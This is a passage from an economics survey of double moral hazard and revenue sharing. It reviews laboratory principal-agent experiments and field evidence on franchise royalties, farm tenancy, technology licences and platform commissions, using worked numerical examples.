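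Karakostas and colleagues observed an average offer of 0.38, which also lies between the self-interested share of 0.27 and the share of 0.57 that would divide the surplus equally. No principal offered exactly 0.27, and over 60 percent of the offers were round numbers. Karakostas and colleagues report that agents received about 47 percent of total earnings, but this includes an endowment of 3,000 that each participant received regardless of the outcome. Without the endowments, an agent with a share of 0.38, no fixed wage and full effort gets only 28 percent of the surplus.

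Principals may also make generous offers because they fear that agents will reject low ones. Agents rejected 11 percent of offered shares below 0.27, 6 percent of those between 0.27 and 0.57, and none above 0.57. Because rejections were rare even for modest shares, Karakostas and colleagues lean towards fairness as the explanation for generous offers. The motives are harder to separate when the interaction is repeated. In the experiment reported in *Fair Offers in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship with Hidden Actions*, principals paid more than the theory predicts, and more still when they kept the same partner. Agents turned down unequal offers in early rounds to get better ones later, which a purely selfish agent might also do.

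A preference for equal payoffs need not lead to an equal split of output. Anderhub, Gächter and Königstein (2002), in *Efficient Contracting and Fair Play in a Simple Principal-Agent Experiment*, allowed negative fixed wages, so the principal could charge the agent as well as pay him. Most behaviour was consistent with the incentives, but they also found fair sharing. An earlier version of the paper suggested that contracts must satisfy an "equity constraint" that the theory had neglected. A principal who can adjust T freely can satisfy such a constraint by lowering T and leaving the share where incentives require it. When T can't satisfy the constraint, fairness raises the share instead. Principals in the experiment by Karakostas and colleagues, for example, could pay a fixed wage but often gave a larger share. Fairness can therefore explain why partners split output evenly, including in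 farm tenancies, but this explanation is strongest where they don't use a fixed transfer.

### When both sides choose effort

None of these experiments can show whether a share balances two efforts. The principal has nothing to do after making her offer, so raising the agent's share never weakens her own incentive. Experiments on revenue sharing in supply chains often concern a different problem. *Contracting in Supply Chains* (Katok and Wu, 2009) compares revenue-sharing, wholesale-price and buyback contracts, but the retailer decides how much stock to order before knowing demand, and neither firm makes a hidden effort.

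In at least two experiments, both parties choose effort under a shared return, though neither experiment lets them negotiate the share freely. The closer of the two is *Fairness and the Optimal Allocation of Ownership Rights* (Fehr, Kremhelmer and Schmidt, 2005), which observed 940 pairings among 188 students, each of whom met ten different partners. The agent invested between 1 and 10 units, and the principal saw his choice before investing between 1 and 10 herself. Each unit cost its investor 12 and added 22 to output.

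With constant costs like these, a self-interested party invests fully if its share is above 12/22, or about 0.55, and otherwise does the minimum. An equal split should therefore be the worst arrangement, with a surplus of 20. Giving one party the whole value should yield 110, and the first-best surplus is 200.

There were three treatments. In the first, the parties began with an equal split and the principal could offer to sell the agent her half. The second gave her the whole project at the start, and she could either hire the agent at a flat wage or give him half. The third repeated the first, except that the equal split stayed in force if the agent refused to buy. The table shows average results for the first two, counting only contracts that the agent accepted. (The principal's income from a sale is a calculation from the average price and her average investment.)

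| Contract | Agent's share s | Agent's investment | Principal's investment | Principal's income | Agent's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, kept | 0.5 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 77.5 | 66.4 |
| Outright sale | 1 | Nearly always 10 | 1.9 | 98 | 18.5 |
| Equal split, given by the owner | 0.5 | 8.9 | 6.5 | 91.4 | 62.9 |
| Flat wage | 0 | 1.3 | 10 | 62.2 | 50.4 |

The equal split produced a surplus of about 144 in the first treatment and 154 in the second, well above the 110 to 117 from giving one party everything. Principals mostly anticipated this, keeping the equal split 64 percent of the time in the first treatment and choosing it 81 percent of the time in the second. Principals who sold earned more than those who shared, but agents refused 31 percent of the offers to sell, which left both parties with nothing. Including those refusals, principals who tried to sell earned 67.9 on average.

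The equal split worked because many principals matched what the agent had invested. Each extra unit the agent invested raised the principal's investment by about 0.89 on average, so investing the maximum was in the agent's own interest. Matching was far from universal, and in 28 percent of cases in the first treatment the principal invested the minimum.

Fehr and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming that some people dislike unequal payoffs and others care only about themselves. If everyone were selfish, the sale would do best. If everyone cared strongly about fairness, both parties would invest fully under any arrangement. With a mixture, the contract matters because it changes how much a fair-minded person gives up by investing. Under an equal split, a principal who is ahead loses 1 by investing another unit and her partner gains 11, so even a mild dislike of being ahead is enough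 to make her invest. After a sale, the same unit costs her 12 and brings him 22.

These numbers also limit how far the results apply to real partnerships. Matching cost the principal almost nothing, and she could see exactly what to match. A franchisee who can't tell how hard the franchisor works doesn't know what to match. The experiment offered only shares of 0, 0.5 and 1, so it's unknown whether a share of 0.6, which would have given the agent a selfish reason to invest fully, would have done better still with a transfer to even out the payoffs.

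The experiment also does not test the formula for the best share. When partners are equally productive, the formula and a norm of equal shares both predict an even split, so a test would need partners with unequal productivities.

Choosing to share may matter as much as sharing itself. In the third treatment, agents refused two-thirds of the sale offers, leaving the equal split in place. After a refusal, the agent invested 6.3 and the principal 3.9, compared with 7.0 and 6.1 when the principal had made no offer. The offer may have soured the relationship, or the principals who made offers may have been more selfish. *Voluntary Teaming and Effort* reports a similar result from games in which two players could each choose between pay based on their own effort and pay based on the team's. Players often chose team pay and earned more with it, but they cooperated significantly less when it was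 the only option.

### Breaking a farm contract

A contract can also fail because each side breaks its promises. *Double Moral Hazard in Contract Farming* (Karakostas, De Souza Monteiro and Adjei, 2025) studies a food buyer who can cut the agreed price after delivery and a farmer who can sell part of the harvest elsewhere. According to the earlier version of the study, *Contract breaching in agricultural markets* (Souza Monteiro), the experiment had 300 participants and three treatments. In the first, only the seller could break the agreement. In the second, both could, and the buyer could cut the price by up to 2. In the third, the buyer chose whether to make the price binding.

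In theory, the buyer's freedom to cut the price should not affect profits. A seller who expects a cut of 2 will insist on a price of 6 instead of 4, so the buyer still pays 4 and both parties' profits are unchanged. By the same reasoning, an agent who expects the principal to neglect the brand pays a lower fixed transfer T.

Participants adjusted only partly to the price cuts. The average contract price rose from 4.2 to 5.1, but buyers then cut it by 1.8. Sellers accepted 54 percent of contracts instead of 70 percent, and sold more of their crop elsewhere. They earned 14 percent more when the buyer had to keep to the price (70.4 against 61.9). Buyers earned slightly less with the binding price (71.7 against 75.0), though the difference was not statistically significant. Souza Monteiro nevertheless calls the binding price better for both sides. Total profit was about 4 percent higher with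 it.

The experiment provides little evidence about the best share because the contract set a price and nobody chose an effort. But it is relevant to the assumption that a principal pays in advance for her own expected shirking. Sellers bore most of the cost, and 81 percent of buyers kept the right to cut the price when they could choose.

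## Contracts observed in the field

Real partners have stronger reasons to get a contract's terms right than participants in an experiment, who risk a few dollars. A franchisee, for example, may put his savings into a contract that lasts fifteen years. But contracts in the field are harder to interpret than laboratory results, because researchers can't see the parties' efforts and the parties chose the agreement themselves. Field studies therefore examine how the shares vary across contracts. If double moral hazard explains sharing, the principal should take a larger share where her effort matters more. If sharing exists for another reason, such as insurance, the agent's lack of cash or the cost of measuring output, the share should depend on other factors.

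### What franchisees pay

Franchising offers the best data, partly because the Federal Trade Commission makes American franchisors disclose their terms. In *The Evolution of Franchising and Franchise Contracts*, Lafontaine and Blair followed about 1,000 business-format chains a year from 1980 to 2006. In such chains the franchisor supplies a way of running the business as well as a brand. In 2006 the median royalty was 5 percent of sales, and more than a quarter of the chains charged exactly that. Most of the others charged between 3 and 7 percent. The up-front fee averaged $27,400.

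| Year | Chains with a royalty on sales | Chains quoting a range of royalty rates | Chains with an advertising fee | Average up-front fee (2001 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 86% | 5% | 44% | 27,900 |
| 1990 | 91% | 11% | 69% | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 92% | 14% | 72% | 22,200 |
| 2006 | 92% | 14% | 75% | 24,000 |

Franchise contracts normally combine a fixed payment with a share of sales, and the share is usually constant. Of 117 franchisors in a survey by Lafontaine, 93 charged the same rate at every level of sales, 18 lowered the rate as sales rose and two raised it. But 40 of 123 also set a minimum payment. For example, a franchisee who owes the greater of 5 percent of sales or $20,000 a year keeps every extra dollar until sales reach $400,000, and 95 cents of each dollar after that. Below that level the franchisor gains nothing from an extra sale, so about a third of these contracts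 are linear only above a certain level of sales.

The royalty rate understates the franchisor's share of the margin left after variable costs. If ingredients, supplies and hourly labour take 60 cents of each extra dollar of sales, a 5 percent royalty gives the franchisor 5 of the remaining 40 cents, or 12.5 percent. The franchisee's share is then 0.875 rather than 0.95, which in the linear-quadratic model implies that the franchisee's effort is 2.6 times as productive as the franchisor's, rather than 4.4 times.

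### Mark-ups in place of royalties

Car dealers, petrol stations and soft-drink bottlers, which accounted for almost three-quarters of franchised sales in 1986, pay no royalty. The manufacturer sells them its product at a mark-up, so it still earns more when they sell more. Fast-food chains could once do something similar by making franchisees buy marked-up supplies. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that Chicken Delight had broken antitrust law by doing this, and Lafontaine and Blair think the ruling pushed chains towards royalties.

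Service franchises charge higher royalties than franchises that sell goods. Double moral hazard seems to predict the opposite, because a hairdresser's or a cleaner's customers care mainly about the franchisee's own work. Mark-ups may explain the difference. Rao and Srinivasan (1995), in *Why Are Royalty Rates Higher in Service‐type Franchises?*, argue that a franchisor who supplies goods can earn part of her share through the wholesale price, while one who supplies only a method cannot. Their tests on several industries supported the model. Lafontaine and Blair add the simpler explanation that many service franchisees work from home with few expenses, so they can afford to give up more of their sales.

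A study that compares only royalty rates therefore mismeasures the principal's share, and the error is largest in chains that sell their own goods.

### A royalty on gross margin

Most convenience-store franchisors in Japan take a percentage of the store's gross margin (sales minus the cost of the goods sold). Nariu, Ueda and Lee (2009), in *Double-sided Moral Hazard and Margin-based Royalty*, explain why a royalty on margin can work better than one on sales when the franchisee sets the prices.

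Suppose a store sells 100 − 10·p lunches a day at a price of p, and that each lunch costs 4.

1. With a royalty of 30 percent of gross margin, the store keeps 70 percent of the margin whatever price it sets. It therefore chooses the price that makes the whole margin largest, which is 7. It sells 30 lunches for a margin of 90, and the franchisor gets 27.
2. A royalty on sales would have to be about 14 percent to raise the same 27. The store would then pay a royalty even on the part of the price that merely covers the cost of the lunch. It would act as if each lunch cost 4.64, raise the price to 7.32 and sell 26.8 lunches. The whole margin would fall to 89.
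3. If the franchisor supplied the lunches, she could undo this by selling them to the store for 3.45, which is less than they cost her. She cannot do that with goods the store buys from somebody else.

Nariu and colleagues build their model around the third point, with a store that also sells goods from an independent producer. Their example is a former liquor store that still buys its own drinks. The loss from the wrong base is only about 1 percent in the lunch example, but it would grow with the royalty.

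In their model, a royalty on gross margin can achieve the first-best because each party either works or doesn't. If each party's work costs 10 and adds 40 to the margin, both will work as long as the franchisor's share is between 25 and 75 percent. This doesn't contradict the team argument, which applies when people can reduce their effort slightly.

Few American chains base royalties on margin, which is odd if margin is the better base. Lafontaine and Blair cite a survey in which 932 of the 1,006 franchisors that charged a percentage royalty based it on sales and six on gross margin. The likely reason is measurement cost. Sadeh and Kacker (2016), in *The Relationship between Initial and Ongoing Fees in Franchising*, note that royalties on net profit are uncommon because profits are hard to monitor and to calculate accurately. A franchisee can pad his costs more easily than he can hide sales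 from a cash register. Gross margin is harder to check than sales but easier than net profit, since the franchisor needs only the store's invoices. Measurement cost may thus explain which base the parties share without explaining why they share.

### Which chains take a larger share

The best-known test of the rival theories, *Agency Theory and Franchising* (Lafontaine 1992), compares 548 American franchisors in 1986. Since nobody can observe a franchisor's effort, Lafontaine used measures of how much the chain depends on it, including the weeks of training the franchisor gives, the number of outlets the chain already had, and the proportion of its life it had spent in business without franchising. Long training and a well-developed format suggest that the franchisor contributes a lot. Other variables were proxies for risk and for the franchisor's need for capital.

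A model with hidden effort on both sides fitted the data better than models of risk sharing or one-sided moral hazard. But the data explained how many outlets a chain franchised much better than they explained its royalty rate.

Lafontaine and Slade suggest a reason. A typical chain uses one franchise contract everywhere, so its only decision about a particular outlet is whether to franchise it or run it with a salaried manager. In the earlier linear-quadratic model, suppose the franchise contract gives the agent a share of 0.8, a salaried manager has a share of zero, and the principal's productivity is 1 everywhere. At an outlet where the agent's productivity is 2, franchising yields a surplus of 2.1 and company operation yields 0.5. Where the agent's productivity is only 0.5, franchising yields 0.3 and company operation yields 0.5. The chain therefore franchises the first outlet and runs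 the second itself. The royalty is 20 percent at every franchised outlet, so data on royalties alone would not show that productivity determined which outlets the chain franchised.

Most tests therefore examine the proportion of outlets that a chain franchises. Lafontaine and Slade review eight studies that use stand-ins for the importance of the franchisor's effort, such as advertising spending, days of training, and the excess of the chain's market value over the book value of its assets. In all eight, chains where the franchisor's effort was more important by these measures franchised less. This is the most consistent field evidence for double moral hazard, but it concerns ownership, and there is another possible explanation. A chain might also keep its outlets to protect a valuable brand from careless franchisees, which would involve hidden effort only on the franchisee's side.

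*Motivations for franchisors to use flat continuing franchise fees*, a survey of Australian franchisors, gives more direct evidence on the principal's effort. It compares chains that charge a fixed sum each period with chains that charge a percentage of sales. Franchisors who charged a fixed sum offered similar kinds of support but less of it, and they monitored franchisees less. The theory predicts this, because a franchisor with no share of sales has no immediate reason to raise them. But causation could also run the other way, if franchisors who never meant to provide much support chose the flat fee. Both explanations fit a model where the share and the principal's effort rise together, and the survey can't distinguish between them.

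Sharing can also depend on what else the agent does. Lafontaine and Slade describe a study by Slade of petrol stations whose operators also ran a repair shop or a convenience store and kept all the income from it. Operators with a convenience store had weaker incentives to sell petrol than those with a repair shop, because convenience stores complement petrol sales more closely than repairs do.

### Terms that rarely change

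*The dynamics of franchise contracting* (Lafontaine and Shaw, 1999) followed about 1,000 franchisors a year from 1980 to 1992. Chains seldom changed their royalty rates or up-front fees, and when they did, the terms did not consistently rise or fall as the chains aged or grew. According to Lafontaine and Slade, lasting differences between chains account for about 85 percent of the variation in these terms, and a chain's industry explains very little of those differences. American chains that expanded into Mexico mostly used their domestic terms there. In Spain, car makers renewed their dealers' contracts every year but gave every dealer of a brand the same contract.

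This stability counts against theories in which the terms should drift. For example, a franchisor might prove that her market is strong by asking for a royalty of 60 percent and a low fee. Once the chain is well known, she no longer needs to prove this, so her royalty should fall and her fee should rise. The insurance motive might also cause drift if a young chain is riskier than an established one. In the earlier version of the study, Lafontaine and Shaw (1996) conclude that their results tend to refute several theories based on risk sharing and asymmetric information. They find more support for franchisor opportunism and, to some extent, for double moral hazard. Opportunism here is the danger that a franchisor who is free to vary the terms will favour some franchisees at the expense of others, so a uniform contract reassures them.

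Double moral hazard implies stability only under particular assumptions, such as those that make the best share independent of market size. It also doesn't explain the 85 percent. A chain's royalty may reflect lasting features of how it produces and monitors, or it may just as well reflect what its founder copied from a competitor. Convention must play some part, because so many chains charge exactly 5 percent, and a formula based on productivities would not repeatedly produce the same round number.

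Setting royalties by convention would cost the parties very little, because the loss in the linear-quadratic model grows with the square of the error. A chain that charges 5 percent when its best royalty is 6 percent loses 0.01 percent of the surplus. An error of 2.5 points, measured as a share of margin, loses only about 0.06 percent. Royalty rates are therefore a weak test of the theory, since chains have almost no reason to get them exactly right.

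### Termination laws

Some American states make it costly for a franchisor to end a franchisee's contract. Brickley (2002), in *Royalty Rates and Upfront Fees in Share Contracts*, used these laws to test whether a franchisor's share rises when her effort becomes more important. A franchisor who can't easily dismiss a careless franchisee must work harder to control quality in other ways, so the laws should raise her share.

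Franchisors headquartered in these states charged lower up-front fees than other franchisors and royalties about one percentage point higher. In the linear-quadratic model, raising the royalty from 5 to 6 percent would require a 10 percent increase in the franchisor's productivity relative to the franchisee's.

The combination of a higher royalty and a lower fee matters more than either change alone. If franchisees were simply willing to pay more for a protected contract, the fee could have risen with the royalty or instead of it. If royalties existed to insure franchisees against bad luck, a law that makes franchisees safer would reduce the need for royalties. Brickley's design also has an advantage over most others because legislatures, rather than franchisors, wrote the laws. However, chains in different states may differ in other ways, and the gain from adjusting a royalty by one point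 is again so small that the change is hard to explain. Either effort responds to royalties more strongly than in the simple model, or the laws also affected royalties in some other way.

Franchisees in the protected states seem to pay more in total. At sales of $500,000 a year, one extra percentage point costs a franchisee $75,000 over fifteen years. That is three times the average up-front fee, so a lower fee could not have made up for it.

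### Fees that do not offset royalties

The fixed transfer T fits the theory less well than the share does. Lafontaine and Blair estimate that up-front fees make up only 5 to 10 percent of what a franchisor collects from an outlet over the life of the contract. In their example, a franchisee with sales of $500,000 a year pays $20,000 on signing and then 5 percent of sales for fifteen years, a total of $375,000 in sales-based payments.

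In the worked case, T was about two-thirds of what the principal collected with a share of 0.8, and it would be about 90 percent with a share of 0.95. Those figures assume that the agent could earn nothing elsewhere and invests no money. A franchisee gives up a salary and pays for the building and equipment, which leaves less for the franchisor to collect in advance. Even so, some franchisors seem to charge less than they could. Sadeh and Kacker point to the queues of applicants at the major chains and to research by Kaufmann and Lafontaine, who found that McDonald's left its franchisees with more than an ordinary profit. Lafontaine and Slade think that franchisors set the fee to cover the cost of setting up an outlet.

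Chains with high royalties don't consistently have low fees, although one might expect them to if T took whatever surplus the share left over. Lafontaine found no negative relationship between royalties and fees in 1986. Sadeh and Kacker combined 26 studies with a total sample of 22,676 and found a small positive correlation. Results vary across the individual studies and can depend on the sample. Lafontaine and Shaw found a strong negative correlation that became positive when they dropped chains with fixed royalties.

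A positive correlation between the royalty and the fixed fee is compatible with the trade-off between them, because the trade-off applies to a given outlet and these studies compare different chains. Suppose one chain has the productivities of the worked case, 2 for the agent and 1 for the principal, so its royalty is 20 percent and its T is 1.44. A second chain has a stronger brand, which raises the agent's productivity to 3 and the principal's to 2. Its best royalty is 31 percent and its T is 3.0. Both terms are higher in the second chain, even though each chain sets T to take all the surplus. The correlation therefore can't show whether franchisors extract everything they can. The small size of the fee is better evidence that they don't.

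### European chains

Chaudey and Fadairo (2009), in *Double-Sided Externalities and Vertical Contracting*, studied 1,869 chains in Germany, France and Spain. They treated the royalty, the advertising fee, the up-front fee and the proportion of company-owned outlets as alternative ways to reward the franchisor, and used a statistical procedure to sort the chains into two groups.

| | Chains relying less on royalties | Chains relying more on royalties |
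|---|---|---|
| Number of chains | 908 | 961 |
| Royalty plus advertising fee, average | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Up-front fee, average | €10,450 | €14,210 |
| Company-owned outlets, average | 12.8% | 6.8% |

Nearly half of these European chains take almost no share of sales, while more than nine in ten of the chains that Lafontaine and Blair studied charge a royalty. If both sides' efforts matter in every chain, the European franchisors with low royalties must have another incentive to work. Owning outlets is one such incentive, and the chains with low royalties do own more outlets. Mark-ups on goods sold to franchisees may be another. Clothing and other personal goods account for 24 percent of the chains with low royalties and 13 percent of the others, while hotels and restaurants make up a larger share of the others. This fits Rao and Srinivasan's argument, although a variable for whether the franchisor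 sells goods to franchisees had no significant effect.

Chaudey and Fadairo then tried to predict which group a chain belongs to. Chains with a larger share of their industry's sales, a proxy for brand value, were more likely to rely on royalties, as the theory suggests. So were chains with a council through which franchisees can monitor the franchisor. But long contracts had the opposite of the predicted effect, and the time a chain spent developing its format had no effect. The hypothesis about brand value was also hard to refute, because they had argued in advance that a strong brand could push a chain either way. The model classified 62 percent of chains correctly, compared with 51 percent for putting every chain in the larger group. Their companion paper on royalties and fees, *Bilateral Moral Hazard and Profit-sharing Vertical Restraints*, also reports results only partly consistent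 with the theory.

### Risk and the choice of partner

In all but two of the studies Lafontaine and Slade review, chains franchised more where sales were more volatile or outlets failed more often. If sharing were a form of insurance, we would expect the reverse, with agents at riskier outlets getting a smaller share. Using several years of data on French chains, Fadairo, Lanchimba and Windsperger find that royalties fall as risk rises (*The Trade-off Between Risk and Royalties in Franchise Contracting*).

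These results are evidence against insurance as the main reason for royalties, but weaker evidence than they seem, because people choose their contracts. In the linear model, a risk-averse agent's share falls as r·σ² rises, where r is the agent's risk aversion and σ² is the variance of luck. Let k_a = 2 and k_p = 1, and suppose that σ² is 1 at steady outlets and 4 at volatile ones. If cautious people (r = 1) take the steady outlets and bold people (r = 0.25) take the volatile ones, then r·σ² is 1 everywhere and every franchisee has a share of two-thirds. An economist comparing the outlets would find that risk has no effect, yet a cautious franchisee who moved to a volatile outlet should get only 0.44. If the bold people had r = 0.1 instead, the volatile outlets would have the higher share, 0.74, and risk would appear to raise the share.

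Lafontaine and Slade report a study by Lo, Ghosh and Lafontaine in which less risk-averse salespeople earned higher commission rates, even though firms set one rate for a whole team. The pattern arose because high commissions in volatile lines of business attracted people who didn't mind the risk.

### Agents without cash

Another rival explanation, that young chains franchise because franchisees bring capital that banks won't lend, is hard to reconcile with how outlet ownership changes over time. If it were right, chains should buy outlets back as they mature. Lafontaine and Slade note that the proportion of company-owned outlets instead stays fairly stable after a chain's first few years of franchising.

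The franchisee's own wealth seems to matter more. In Fan, Kühn and Lafontaine (2013), *Financial constraints and moral hazard*, collateral helps to motivate the franchisee, since someone who has pledged his house will work hard to keep the outlet open. They use housing wealth to measure the collateral available in a region, and find that chains start franchising later and grow more slowly where it is low. House prices depend little on any one franchisor's plans, so they are better evidence than a franchisor's own choices. The finding supplements double moral hazard rather than replacing it, because collateral gives the franchisee a reason to work that doesn't depend on his share but does nothing to motivate the franchisor.

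### Farm tenancy

Farm tenancies range from fixed rents through crop shares to wages, and here the evidence for double moral hazard is weaker. *Contract choice in agriculture with joint moral hazard in effort and risk* (Ghatak and Pandey, 2000) cites a study of the American Midwest by Allen and Lueck, who found that crops with more variable yields were no more likely to be sharecropped, which counts against insurance as the reason for sharing. But many of the landlords lived elsewhere and the tenants made all the decisions, so the landlord's effort can't have been the main reason either. An earlier study by Rao found that Indian tenants paid cash rent for land under high-variance crops and a share for low-variance ones such as rice.

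Ghatak and Pandey propose that sharecropping discourages poor tenants from taking risks. Suppose a tenant can grow a crop worth 10 for certain, or one worth 20 half the time and nothing otherwise. He has no savings, so he can pay his rent only out of the harvest.

1. With a fixed rent of 6, the safe crop leaves him 4. The risky one leaves him 14 half the time, or 7 on average, because he pays nothing after a failure. He gambles, and the landlord's average income falls from 6 to 3.
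2. With half the crop and no rent, he expects 5 from either crop and has no reason to gamble. The landlord also expects 5.
3. The price of this protection is that he keeps only half of what an extra hour's work produces.

Among linear contracts, a fixed rent is provably best if only the tenant's effort is hidden, and a fixed wage if only the tenant's choice of risk is hidden. A share can be best only when both are hidden. These results don't require the landlord to work, so the theory can account for share contracts with absentee landlords.

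Ghatak and Pandey's theory also makes a prediction that separates it from the insurance theory. In the insurance theory, variable output leads the parties to choose a lower share for the tenant, whereas in Ghatak and Pandey's, a higher share leads the tenant to make output more variable. Rao's Indian crops fit Ghatak and Pandey's prediction, though some crops are riskier than others whoever grows them. A sharper test would compare the same crop under different contracts. Ghatak and Pandey point out that the data in Shaban's study would allow this, but that Shaban looked only at average yields.

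Allen and Lueck's own explanation relies on measurement cost. A tenant who pays cash rent has a reason to exhaust the soil, because he keeps all of the extra harvest while the landlord owns the damaged land. A crop share weakens this incentive, but someone has to weigh and divide the crop, and the tenant may under-report it. Share contracts should therefore be more common where the soil is easy to damage and the harvest is easy to measure.

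Insurance remains a possible explanation for sharing, however. In *Endogenous Matching and the Empirical Determinants of Contract Form*, Ackerberg and Botticini (2002) studied tenancies in early Renaissance Tuscany, where particular kinds of tenant tended to work particular kinds of land. Once they allowed for this matching, tenants' dislike of risk appeared to influence the choice of contract. Other studies may therefore find no link between risk and sharing because they do not account for matching.

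### Licences and platforms

A technology licence often combines a fixed payment with a royalty on the licensee's sales. The licensor's effort is easiest to recognise when the licence covers know-how, the practical knowledge that a patent leaves out, because somebody has to teach it and a court can't judge how well. Macho-Stadler, Martínez-Giralt and Pérez-Castrillo (1996), in *The role of information in licensing contract design*, studied contracts between Spanish and foreign firms and found that licences with know-how relied more on royalties than licences without it. Risk sharing alone doesn't explain that difference. Jensen and Thursby (2001), in *Proofs and Prototypes for Sale*, surveyed 62 American universities and found that most licensed inventions were so early in development that the licensee needed the inventor's help. A fixed payment alone would give the inventor no reason to help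 after the licence was signed.

Online platforms take a share too, but usually with hardly any fixed transfer. When Apple opened its App Store in 2008, it kept 30 percent of developers' sales and charged them an annual fee of $99. Hagiu and Wright's model of shared revenue could apply, since both Apple and the developers put in hidden effort. But without a substantial T, the commission must pay for the platform and divide the surplus as well as motivate both sides. A 30 percent commission could mean that Apple's effort matters a great deal, or only that developers had nowhere else to go. Apple halved the rate for small developers in 2021. Small developers' effort may matter more relative to Apple's than large developers' effort does, which would justify a larger share, but Apple was also under pressure from regulators and in court over its fees. Without a fixed transfer that can adjust separately,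 one can't distinguish these explanations by looking at the commission alone.
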